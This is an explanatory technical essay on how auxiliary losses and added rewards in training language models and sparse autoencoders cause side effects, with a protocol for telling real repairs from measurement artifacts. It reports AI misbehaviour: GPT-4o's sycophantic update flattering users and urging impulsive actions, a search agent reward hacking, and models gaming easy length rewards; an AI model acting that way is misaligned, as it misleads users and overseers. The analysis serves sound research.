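Balancing the load doesn't guarantee that experts learn different things, since four identical experts could each take a quarter of the tokens. Some researchers therefore add further auxiliary losses to counteract the remaining redundancy.

Hu and colleagues add two. One penalizes the squared cosine similarity between the internal activations of experts that process the same token. Two experts with a similarity of 0.8 incur a penalty of 0.64, and two with perpendicular activations incur none. The other rewards the router for sending tokens confidently along consistent paths, such as from expert 3 in one layer to expert 5 in the next. They tested these losses with and without the z-loss, an older auxiliary term that keeps the router's scores from growing too large. For models with 7 billion parameters, validation perplexity was:

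| Terms added to load balancing | Standard design | DeepSeek-style design |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.68 | 9.56 |
| A corrective loss from 2025 | 9.84 | 9.81 |
| z-loss | 9.52 | 9.46 |
| Hu and colleagues' two losses | 9.48 | 9.47 |
| z-loss and the two losses | 9.42 | 9.39 |

The 2025 loss, which spreads out the router's scores and makes experts' outputs less alike, worsened predictions in both designs. The two new losses improved predictions, but only about as much as the z-loss alone. The best result used all the terms, so the engineer has four auxiliary coefficients to set instead of one.

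An auxiliary loss can also help in one phase of training and hurt in another. The 2025 loss harmed pretraining, but when Hu and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-MoE, a 16-billion-parameter model, it raised the GSM8K score from 26.6% to 29.0%. Their own two losses raised the score to 32.8%, while the z-loss lowered it to 17.9%. Across eight benchmarks, their two losses raised scores by an average of 3.9 points, although one coding score fell slightly.

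Hu and colleagues prove that each of their losses is compatible with a perfectly even load, but not that training will find an arrangement that satisfies both. They also report that adding the losses didn't destabilize load balancing in practice. They built the losses into Megatron-LM, whose core library was among those that Qiu and colleagues criticized for balancing over micro-batches. Balancing over larger batches might therefore have removed some of the redundancy without any new loss terms.

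Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, instead use labels for the subject of each text. They average the router's probabilities over each subject and reward differences between those averages. The balancing loss doesn't distinguish between variety within a subject and variety between subjects, so the new term is meant to shift some of it to the second kind. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks:

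| Model size | Balancing loss only | With 3 subject labels | With 49 subject labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 34.13 | 33.98 | 34.91 |
| 8 billion | 35.10 | 35.54 | 35.77 |
| 15 billion | 35.59 | 36.34 | 36.65 |

The finer labels helped at every size, but the coarse ones slightly lowered the average for the smallest model. About half of the 15-billion-parameter model's gain with 49 labels came from one set of science questions. On that set, the 15-billion-parameter model without the new term scored below its 3-billion-parameter counterpart, so the baseline may have been unusually low.

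The evidence for specialization is stronger. Li and colleagues shuffled the router's vectors in one layer at a time, so that tokens went to the wrong experts. In most layers, this raised perplexity more in the models trained with the new term, so their experts were less interchangeable. Training was about 2% slower with 49 labels, and text generation speed hardly changed. These results suggest that the load was not seriously imbalanced, though speed measures load only indirectly.

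Each new term is also another chance for an error. *LoRA-Mixer* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses small trained add-ons to a language model as experts. Li, Song and colleagues found that the balancing loss made routing too uniform, so they added an entropy term to make the router more decisive about each token, which means lowering the entropy. But the printed formula subtracts the entropy from a loss that training minimizes, so it rewards higher entropy and would make the problem worse. They report gains on several benchmarks, but the formula and the explanation can't both describe the loss used to get those results.

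## Extra reward signals that change a language model's behaviour

Load-balancing losses act on a model's internal routing, but many of the terms that engineers add in post-training score what the model writes. Developers commonly score each answer for several qualities, such as correctness, format and whether users like it, and add up the results:

$$r = w_1r_1 + w_2r_2 + \dots + w_nr_n$$

In the last training stage described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek summed a reward for correct reasoning, reward-model scores for helpfulness and safety, and a reward for keeping to one language.

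Each new reward lowers the relative weight of the others. With two equally weighted rewards, each has half of the total weight, and adding another equal one reduces that to a third. Suppose a user asks about a flawed business plan, and the model samples two answers:

| Answer | Quality | Predicted user approval | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

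The candid answer scores 0.2 higher on quality, so training favours it when quality is the only reward. The answer that gives praise scores 0.4 higher on approval, so the two answers tie when approval has a weight of 0.5, half that of quality. At equal weights, training favours praise, even though the quality scores and their weight haven't changed. A new reward that gave both answers the same score couldn't change their order, so dilution matters only when the new reward ranks the answers differently from the old ones.

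GRPO also divides every advantage by the standard deviation of the group's total rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that in a group of two, this always gives +0.71 and −0.71, however close the totals are. If praise made an answer win by only 0.001, it would therefore reverse the update as completely as if the margin were 0.2. A reward's influence also depends on how much it varies within the group. According to *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into programs, a reward with high variance can dominate the sum whatever weights the engineers intended. If every answer in a group is wrong, the correctness reward contributes nothing, so the other rewards determine the whole update.

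Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly all of it within about 100 steps while its correctness fell. In a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers exceeded the limit. On AIME problems, the number changed clearly only at a weight of 0.25. Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately before adding them, but the model still learned to earn the length reward first.

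### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which made it much more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

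OpenAI noticed the problem by monitoring early use, then looked back at what had changed. Its explanation, which it calls an early assessment, fits the two-answer example well but is an inference. OpenAI reports no experiment that removed only the ratings reward. It restored the previous model within days, but that undid all the changes at once, so the rollback doesn't show which one was responsible.

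Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations and a small test with users had given good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. Its user tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they could easily have the same bias as the new reward.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

The second case began with a verbal habit in ChatGPT, whose use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The habit grew with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That style made up 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, so it averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as other styles.

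The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language, which explains some of this. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give outputs with those words higher scores. This is stronger evidence than in the GPT-4o case because it identifies a particular reward that favoured the behaviour.

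How the habit spread is less certain. OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. OpenAI infers that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. This could happen directly, because the model uses the same parameters with and without the prompt. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which a model's outputs become examples for later supervised fine-tuning, and it found many examples with creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It does not estimate how much each route contributed.

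OpenAI retired the Nerdy style in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy style, but it still used the words more than GPT-5.4. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward, the reused examples or both could explain the increase. OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent, to suppress the words.

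OpenAI added the ratings reward to get answers that users liked, and the Nerdy reward to give a playful style to people who chose it, rather than to fix training failures. Both still show how side effects can arise, because a reward added as a fix is also combined with the other rewards and changes the same parameters.

### Length penalties

A length penalty often fixes a real problem, since reinforcement learning can make answers longer without making them better. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), final answers grew rapidly without a penalty while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length, which suggests the model was exploiting a reward that favoured long answers. With the penalty, both grew at a reasonable pace. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) also reports unbounded growth without a length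 penalty. Under plain GRPO, by contrast, answers shrank to almost nothing, and combining the penalty with a reward for good reasoning steps kept their length stable.

A length penalty can overwhelm the reward for a correct answer. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common form, in which a correct answer of $\ell$ tokens earns $1-\gamma\ell$ and a wrong one earns 0. With $\gamma = 0.0001$, a correct answer earns 0.8 at 2,000 tokens and 0 at 10,000, so solving a hard problem that needs 10,000 tokens earns no more than getting it wrong. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that accuracy can collapse when the penalty coefficient is too high.

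A token penalty can also come to dominate during training. Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping*, describe this occurring once answers exceed a certain length, after which training gradually collapses and accuracy drifts down. When they trained a 14-billion-parameter model with each of two existing token penalties, overall accuracy fell from 64.8% to 63.9% with one and 62.6% with the other. Neither penalty made answers much shorter, and one increased their average length from 3,513 tokens to 5,009.

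The reasoning also became more fragmented. It averaged 27 segments without a penalty, but 52 with one of the token penalties and 142 with the other, and most of these were very short. Song and colleagues think the model took many quick, small steps to maintain its performance. Someone checking the reasoning would have many more changes of direction to follow, although a segment count doesn't measure readability. The paper's own method penalizes the number of segments instead, short ones most heavily. It kept accuracy at 64.7% with 21 segments, but shortened answers by only 1%, or by 6% with GRPO.

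Other experiments did shorten the output, but with worse side effects. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a penalty on the length of the whole answer cut reasoning by over 56% but lowered accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems by 3.9 points. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), a penalty that began at 8,000 tokens lowered accuracy from 24.6% to 20.9%, and the median reasoning length ended at about 4,000 tokens, half that threshold.

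Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, investigated sudden collapses by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with different length rewards. On the same 500 MATH problems, they found:

| Training reward | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Correctness only | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Correctness minus a penalty on every answer's length | 68.0% | 561 |
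| Correctness plus a bonus for short correct answers, one run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| The same reward, another run | 59.6% | 591 |
| An adaptive bonus for short correct answers | 88.4% | 2,134 |

Training on correctness alone already shortened answers by 26% with no loss of accuracy. The eight cases in which the reward varied continuously with the length of wrong answers all collapsed.

The way GRPO normalizes rewards helps explain this. If all the answers to a question are wrong, their rewards differ only because of the length penalty. In a group of two, the shorter wrong answer then gets an advantage of +0.71, the same as a correct answer would get next to a wrong one. Normalization cancels the penalty's coefficient, so even a tiny penalty has its full effect on such groups. The same happens when all the answers are right and short ones earn a bonus, which may be why one of the two runs with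 that bonus collapsed.

Lee and colleagues' evidence on tiny penalties is harder to interpret. They report collapses with coefficients on wrong answers from 0.01 to 0.10, but the formula they print for these runs gives longer wrong answers a slightly higher reward, while their explanation assumes the opposite. Either the formula contains a mistake or the collapses had another cause.

Their adaptive version raises the bonus slowly while accuracy holds and lowers it faster when accuracy falls, but accuracy on the hardest problems still dropped from 78.4% to 74.6%. They also warn that shorter reasoning can be less transparent and hide brittle thinking. More generally, penalizing signs of misconduct in visible reasoning can remove those signs without stopping the misconduct.

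### Keeping to one language

Reinforcement learning can also make a model's reasoning hard to read by changing its language. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained without first being shown worked examples, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same reasoning. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found a more systematic drift, in which reasoning in other languages reverted to the language that dominated pretraining.

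For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. If a correct answer earns 1, a correct answer reasoned entirely in the wrong language scores the same as a wrong answer reasoned entirely in the target language. In DeepSeek's test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same but slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek accepted this drop because people find the output easier to read.

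*Think Natively* (2025) suggests how a language reward can reduce accuracy. When the researchers removed this reward from the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy improved, but the model answered every question in English. The reward had evidently been making the model use languages in which it reasoned less well. Keeping the reward can still be the right choice, since a more accurate answer in English is of little use to people who can't read English.

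A language reward, like a length reward, is easy to earn. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) describes giving a language reward half the weight of the other rewards, to keep it from dominating early training and reducing the model's use of evidence.

### Mixing in pretraining text

RLHF can weaken skills that its rewards don't measure. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), translation and reading comprehension steadily worsened as the reward rose, while common-sense performance improved and then declined. Early stopping and other methods that don't need pretraining data preserved more of these skills but lowered the reward.

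For InstructGPT, OpenAI instead kept training the model on ordinary text alongside RLHF. The combined loss is

$$L = L_{\text{RLHF}} + \gamma L_{\text{pretrain}}, \qquad L_{\text{pretrain}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to a pretraining text $x$. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), this greatly reduced the losses on standard benchmarks without making people like the answers less. A KL penalty acts only on the answers the model generates in training, whereas this term covers whatever is in the pretraining text. That breadth is useful for preserving skills, but it could also preserve habits that developers would rather remove.

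Developers who build on someone else's model often can't get its pretraining data. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes using the supervised fine-tuning data instead. This fix for forgetting seems narrower, because it may do little for skills that the fine-tuning examples don't cover. It may also matter less than it once did, since *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning across several models and tasks, though it may still cause some.

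### Gating on correctness

One reply to the problem of easy secondary rewards is to pay them only when the answer is correct. Liu and colleagues tried this with their 4,000-token limit. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward for any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
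| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward for any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Gating raised accuracy with both methods, and with GDPO the model became more accurate than it was before training. More answers also exceeded the length limit, so some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning.

With this gate, a wrong answer always scores lower than a correct one. But training maximizes the average reward, so it can still trade accuracy for brevity. Suppose one way of solving a problem is always right but exceeds the limit, and another stays within it but is right only 60% of the time. The long method always earns 1. The short one earns 2 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.2, so the policy with the highest average reward uses the less accurate method. Unlike a potential-based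 bonus, a gated reward can change which policy is best.

Verma's search agent provides some small-scale evidence for gating. Verma first trained the agent on the sum of five terms: a score for overlap with the known answer, a reward for basing answers on retrieved text, and penalties for tool calls, repeated searches and malformed commands. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, while exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma doubled the maximum answer length in case truncation was the cause, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

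Verma then changed the reward to

$$r = F + F\sigma(F)\,A$$

where $F$ is the overlap score, $A$ is the total of the other four terms, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The multiplier $F\sigma(F)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at $F = 0.5$ and 0.73 for a perfect one. Compare a poor answer that shows good search behaviour with a better answer that shows none:

| Answer | Overlap $F$ | Other terms $A$ | Plain sum | Gated reward |
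|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor answer, good search behaviour | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| Better answer, no credit for behaviour | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The gate restores the order that the extra terms had reversed. Making it smooth gives partly correct answers partial credit. Verma argues that it must be smooth to keep the reward differentiable, but policy-gradient training treats the reward as a number and never differentiates it. As a side effect, the gate removes the penalties from wrong answers, so a wrong answer after a dozen repeated searches is penalised no more than a wrong answer after one.

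Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped with the gate in place. In later comparisons, a run with the plain sum didn't collapse but did worse than the gated version. A run with only the overlap score did collapse, and the agent made far too many searches, so the extra rewards also prevented a failure. Verma couldn't establish which of the extra rewards mattered, because the run without the retrieved-text reward ran out of memory at about step 618, Verma paused the run without the tool-call penalty at about step 250, and the run without the repeated-search penalty hadn't started. These results all come from one small agent.

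Gating also requires the agent to get some answers right. If it almost always fails, it rarely receives the secondary rewards and learns almost nothing from them. In that case, Verma suggests starting with supervised fine-tuning, partial credit or easier questions.

Developers can also limit when a reward applies. DeepSeek saw a helpfulness reward rise while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell, so it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's final stage. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes the opposite schedule for Kimi K2.5, a model that can divide work among sub-agents. Its developers first rewarded parallel work and completed subtasks, then reduced both rewards to zero so that the final policy would optimize only the main task. They haven't published enough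 detail to show how much this schedule helped.

### Which effects count as misalignment

The word "misalignment" fits best when a system competently does something its developers or users don't want, and less well when the system has just become worse at its task. By this standard, the sycophantic GPT-4o was misaligned. The previous version gave more balanced answers, so the model was capable of them, but the update pushed it towards pleasing users at their own expense. OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy.

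Verma's ungated agent is a milder case. It learned to look like a careful researcher while answering fewer questions correctly, which is misaligned with the purpose of the training, though the stakes were low. The goblin metaphors were also unwanted, but calling the overuse of one metaphor misalignment would make the word almost meaningless. The spread of the habit is more worrying than the habit itself, because a harmful behaviour could spread in the same way.

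Most side effects of rewards added to fix a training failure are better described as lost capability. If a length penalty trains a model to stop thinking after 600 tokens, the model gives bad answers to hard problems, but it isn't pursuing anything at the user's expense. DeepSeek-R1's slightly lower coding performance is a milder case, because DeepSeek measured the loss and accepted it.

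## How to tell a repair from a misleading measurement

Engineers can accept a side effect, as DeepSeek did, if they can measure it. That is harder when an auxiliary term also changes the measurement, because the measurement can improve even if the underlying problem remains.

WashU's *One researcher’s artifact is another’s result* describes a two-part definition of an experimental artifact that philosopher Carl Craver and anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen have proposed. First, something has to disturb the causal chain between the thing a researcher studies and the reading. Second, whether that makes the reading an artifact depends on what the researcher wants to learn. For example, kidney stones produce sparkles in a sonogram, which mislead an anatomist because the kidney itself contains nothing like them, but help a doctor find the stones.

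A measurement of a trained system is an artifact with respect to a claim if people take it as evidence for the claim, but the training method or the metric would have produced much the same result even if the claim were false. An accurate number can be an artifact. For example, a count of only 38 dead latents may be correct, but it is misleading as evidence that an SAE found more concepts if a revival loss would have produced the same count whether or not it had.

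### When a term optimizes its own test

AuxK sends gradient to latents that have not fired recently, and engineers often judge it by counting the latents that have not fired. In the medical search SAEs of Bouchacourt and Brison, the number of dead latents fell with AuxK, but search didn't improve. The loss acted on latents that had stayed silent for a whole pass through the training data, and the count covered latents that never fired on the training documents or queries. These definitions are nearly the same, so the lower count shows only that the loss made the latents it targeted fire.

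*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports a case where AuxK seems to have done no harm. An SAE for a physics model had 286 dead latents at the end of training without AuxK and none with it, while reconstruction quality barely changed. The count could also have fallen to zero if the revived latents were useless. It is still worth recording, because a count that didn't fall would show that AuxK had failed.

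### When a sound number stands for something else

Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that an SAE reproduces. It measures reconstruction accurately, but researchers often also take it as a sign that the SAE has found the model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested this on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

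They also trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some parts at or near random values. These scored about as well as ordinary SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing what the model knows. The result is less damning for one of the three designs, because it let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction could still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to its starting point, so the SAE could learn a good deal.

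*SynthSAEBench* offers a larger and more realistic test. Each artificial activation is a 768-dimensional sum of the directions of the features present, on average about 34 out of 16,384. 10,880 of the features form 128 trees, in which a child can occur only with its parent and siblings never occur together. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for real language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. The researchers trained five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs for each setting.

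The researchers measured how closely the latents' directions matched the true ones, and how well each latent detected its closest feature. Matryoshka SAEs generally did best on both measures despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit what the previous ones left over, reconstructed best but learned poor features. Increasing the overlap between the true directions made these SAEs explain even more variance but learn worse features. They seem to have improved reconstruction by exploiting the overlap.

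The benchmark's design may favour Matryoshka SAEs. Their three smallest nested dictionaries had 128, 512 and 2,048 latents, the same as the numbers of features at the top three levels of the trees. Matryoshka SAEs also led when the researchers used deeper trees with fewer branches, but there were still 128 trees, so the smallest dictionary still matched the top level. Even the best SAE scored only about 0.88 out of 1 as a feature detector, compared with 0.97 for simple classifiers trained on the correct labels. Real language models may be harder still, since some of their features may not be single directions.

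### Matching directions and silent latents

In tests with known features, researchers often count a feature as recovered if some latent points in nearly the same direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) checked whether such latents also have the expected causal effect. Bal trained a small network to compress 32 features into eight numbers, of which the network learned to represent 22 features. Bal trained two TopK SAEs on those numbers, a good one with $k=4$ and a deliberately poor one with $k=13$. For each feature, Bal found the latent with the most similar direction, presented the feature alone, and removed the latent to see whether the output changed.

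The abstract reports that up to 77% of the features that passed a similarity threshold of 0.90 in the poor SAE were causally inert. This figure is misleading, because it refers to 17 of all 22 nearest matches, and the paper identifies only one of those 17 as having passed the threshold. Bal later retrained both SAEs with stricter control of randomness and got much lower rates:

| | Good SAE | Poor SAE |
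|---|---|---|
| Features that passed the threshold | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Passed, but the latent never fired for the feature | 2 | 3 |

In the original run, only about 11% of features had passed in the poor SAE, so its results varied greatly between runs.

All five silent matches have the same cause. The small network stored some pairs of features as opposite directions, and the SAE used one latent for each pair. Since a latent can't be negative, it fires for one feature of the pair and never for the other. The similarity score ignored the sign, so the latent matched both features with similarities above 0.98. Keeping the sign would have ruled out all five matches. *SynthSAEBench* also ignores the sign when it compares directions, but it lets each latent match only one feature.

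The silent latents could still affect the output. When Bal forced them to negative values, the missing features appeared strongly. So these latents would be useless for monitoring those features but could steer them. Removing a latent can also make its role look smaller than it is. *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out that several latents or words may carry the same information, so a behaviour can survive the loss of one latent.

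Bal's rates come from one toy network and a single run of each SAE. On a published SAE for GPT-2, Bal lowered the threshold to 0.5, and seven of 83 concepts passed. One of the seven had a silent latent. Seven concepts are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

### Unstable sets of latents

Some researchers compare whole sets of active latents to judge whether two texts have similar meanings. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested a natural assumption behind this method, that adding a compatible detail should add latents without removing any, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. They put up to five adjectives before each of 200 nouns and recorded which latents were active at the noun. The adjectives typically switched off 20–60% of the noun's original latents, and more adjectives switched off more.

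On artificial data, sufficiently wide SAEs passed the same kind of test. A TopK SAE can't pass it, because it always has the same number of active latents and each new one must displace an old one. In that design, the instability is an artifact of how the SAE enforces sparsity. The cause is less clear for the other designs. Matryoshka SAEs showed similar losses, so absorption probably isn't the main explanation. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer, so the model may already have used that information. The model has also processed "yellow" by the time it reaches "shovel", so its activation at "shovel" may really have changed.

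Treating latents as either on or off can also exaggerate the change. A latent whose score falls from just above its threshold to just below it counts as lost, even though the score barely changed. Among the lost latents that had been active in an earlier layer, Bolik and colleagues found that about 80% had scores near zero at the noun, and only a few had strongly negative ones. But for SAEs with learned thresholds, their "near-zero" range extended up to the threshold, so we can't tell from this result how many latents narrowly missed the threshold.

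### When the definition hides what is left

Whether a latent counts as dead depends on how many inputs someone checks. Suppose a latent fires at random on one input in 500,000:

| Inputs checked | Chance that the latent looks dead |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 82% |
| 1 million | 14% |
| 10 million | Almost 0% |

An engineer could report fewer dead latents just by checking more inputs. The neutrino researchers tried windows from 256 to 8,192 training steps for deciding which latents AuxK should revive.

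In *SynthSAEBench*, the latents that looked dead did fire occasionally, but calling them alive would hide a real failure. Even the rarest feature in the benchmark occurs in roughly one input in 2,000, or about 500 times in a million, so a latent that fires once or twice in a million inputs can't be a good detector of any of them. Reporting how often each latent fires, instead of a count of dead latents, would show this.

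### A test protocol

Six tests can help to distinguish a repair from an artifact:

1. Train without the term and change nothing else. This shows the term's total effect in that setup. If there are several added terms, engineers should also remove them in combination, because their effects can interact. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that several improvements to language models together made training 7.9 times as efficient, while multiplying their separate gains predicted 21.7 times.
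2. Vary the coefficient, with several random seeds at each value. A side effect that grows with the coefficient probably comes from the term. The absence of such a trend doesn't rule out a side effect, because normalization can cancel the coefficient, as it did with some length penalties. Several seeds show whether a difference is larger than chance. Bouchacourt and Brison's average of 38 dead latents, for example, had a 95% margin of ±116 over three runs.
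3. Switch the term off late in training, and compare the result with a run that keeps it for the same number of steps. If the metric quickly gets worse, the term was holding it up. If it doesn't, the repair may have lasted, or an early side effect may have become fixed, as in the routing of experts. This test can't show what training without the term would have produced. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) draws the same distinction for parts removed from a finished model.
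4. Log every term separately, before and after multiplying by its coefficient, along with the size of its gradient. This shows when a term begins to dominate training. The gradient matters because a KL penalty can have a correct logged value and still do nothing.
5. Use an outcome measure that the term can't touch. The loss shouldn't include it, and engineers shouldn't use it to choose the coefficient or the final checkpoint.
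6. Remove the suspected cause instead of the symptom. For dead latents, this could mean centering the activations and turning AuxK off. If the failure disappears, the diagnosis is probably right, and the independent measure can show which repair works better.

The outcome measure is often the hardest part, because it can be faulty too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined a common test that removes a few latents and checks whether a classifier loses a misleading association, such as one between doctors and men. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the known features of artificial data, but 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher. When the test removed 500 latents, better SAEs tended to score worse.

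Chanin also compared four similar SAEs on 34 metrics, with three training seeds each. On nine of the metrics, a different SAE scored best with each seed. A test that trained simple classifiers on 113 datasets was the most reliable, though it distinguished similar designs poorly. Engineers can check a new measure in the same way, by applying it to systems they know are good or bad before using it to judge an auxiliary term.

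Even the primary loss can be a poor substitute for an outcome measure. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 published changes to the standard design of language models. One change to how the model weighs earlier tokens raised the validation loss by only 2.4% but lowered average accuracy on 12 benchmarks by 16 percentage points.

### An invented example

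Suppose a team trains an SAE with 10,000 latents to monitor a chatbot. Before training, it sets aside 200 labelled concepts and decides to count how many of them have a latent that detects them well. These invented results are averages over five seeds, and differences of up to about four concepts could be due to chance:

| Run | Dead latents | Concepts detected |
|---|---|---|
| No revival loss | 3,000 | 120 |
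| Revival loss, coefficient 1/32 | 400 | 119 |
| Revival loss, coefficient 1/4 | 50 | 97 |
| Coefficient 1/4, switched off for the last fifth of training | 1,900 | 111 |
| Centered activations, no revival loss | 200 | 142 |

The run with a coefficient of 1/4 has the fewest dead latents, but it also detects the fewest concepts. The smaller coefficient revives most of the dead latents without clearly affecting detection, so a lower count of dead latents is not evidence of a better monitor.

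Switching off the larger revival loss lets nearly two-thirds of the revived latents die again, but 14 of the 23 lost concepts come back, so much of the harm came from continuing to apply the loss to the SAE. Centering leaves few dead latents and detects the most concepts, which suggests that the offset was a major cause of the original problem. The team should choose centering, although the 200 concepts may not represent everything it needs to monitor.

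### Objections to these tests

Engineers usually run these tests on small models because large ones need much more compute, but the results may not transfer. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, only two of the 19 architecture changes clearly improved a 1.2-billion-parameter model after a correction for the number of comparisons. One of those two then failed to train at 3 billion parameters with all three seeds. The changes that did train at the larger size all kept the direction of their effect, but the helpful ones ranked differently. Auxiliary terms may transfer better or worse than architecture changes.

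Results from small models can also be misleading because these models are harder to tune, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which recommends exploring their settings thoroughly before scaling up. This is another reason to vary the coefficient, since a comparison at one badly chosen value may not be good evidence of the term's effect. A sensible compromise is to run the full protocol on a small model and repeat only the most important comparisons on a larger one.

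Sometimes training fails without the repair, which leaves nothing to compare. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) repaired training by periodically resetting the activation thresholds of dead latents. Every run with resets remained stable, while every run without them destabilized at least in part. In one set of smaller pilots without resets, 8 of 16 SAEs destabilized. Comparing only the stable ones with repaired SAEs would be biased, because they may be the ones that needed the repair least. Engineers can instead try a weaker repair, switch it off once training is stable, or compare it with a different repair. These comparisons can reveal side effects of the repair's strength or design, but not its full effect.

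Published evidence also probably favours patches that helped. If 20 teams test a useless patch and each has a 5% chance of seeing an improvement by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will see an improvement. If only successful teams publish, every paper on the patch will report a success. This could explain why only a few of the changes that Zhao and colleagues tested worked, although earlier papers had claimed gains for them. The earlier gains could also have been real but dependent on the original scale or tuning. For side effects, the bias could run in either direction, because a dramatic failure is easy to publish, while a patch that made no difference may get only a few lines in an appendix, as AuxK did in Bouchacourt and Brison's paper.
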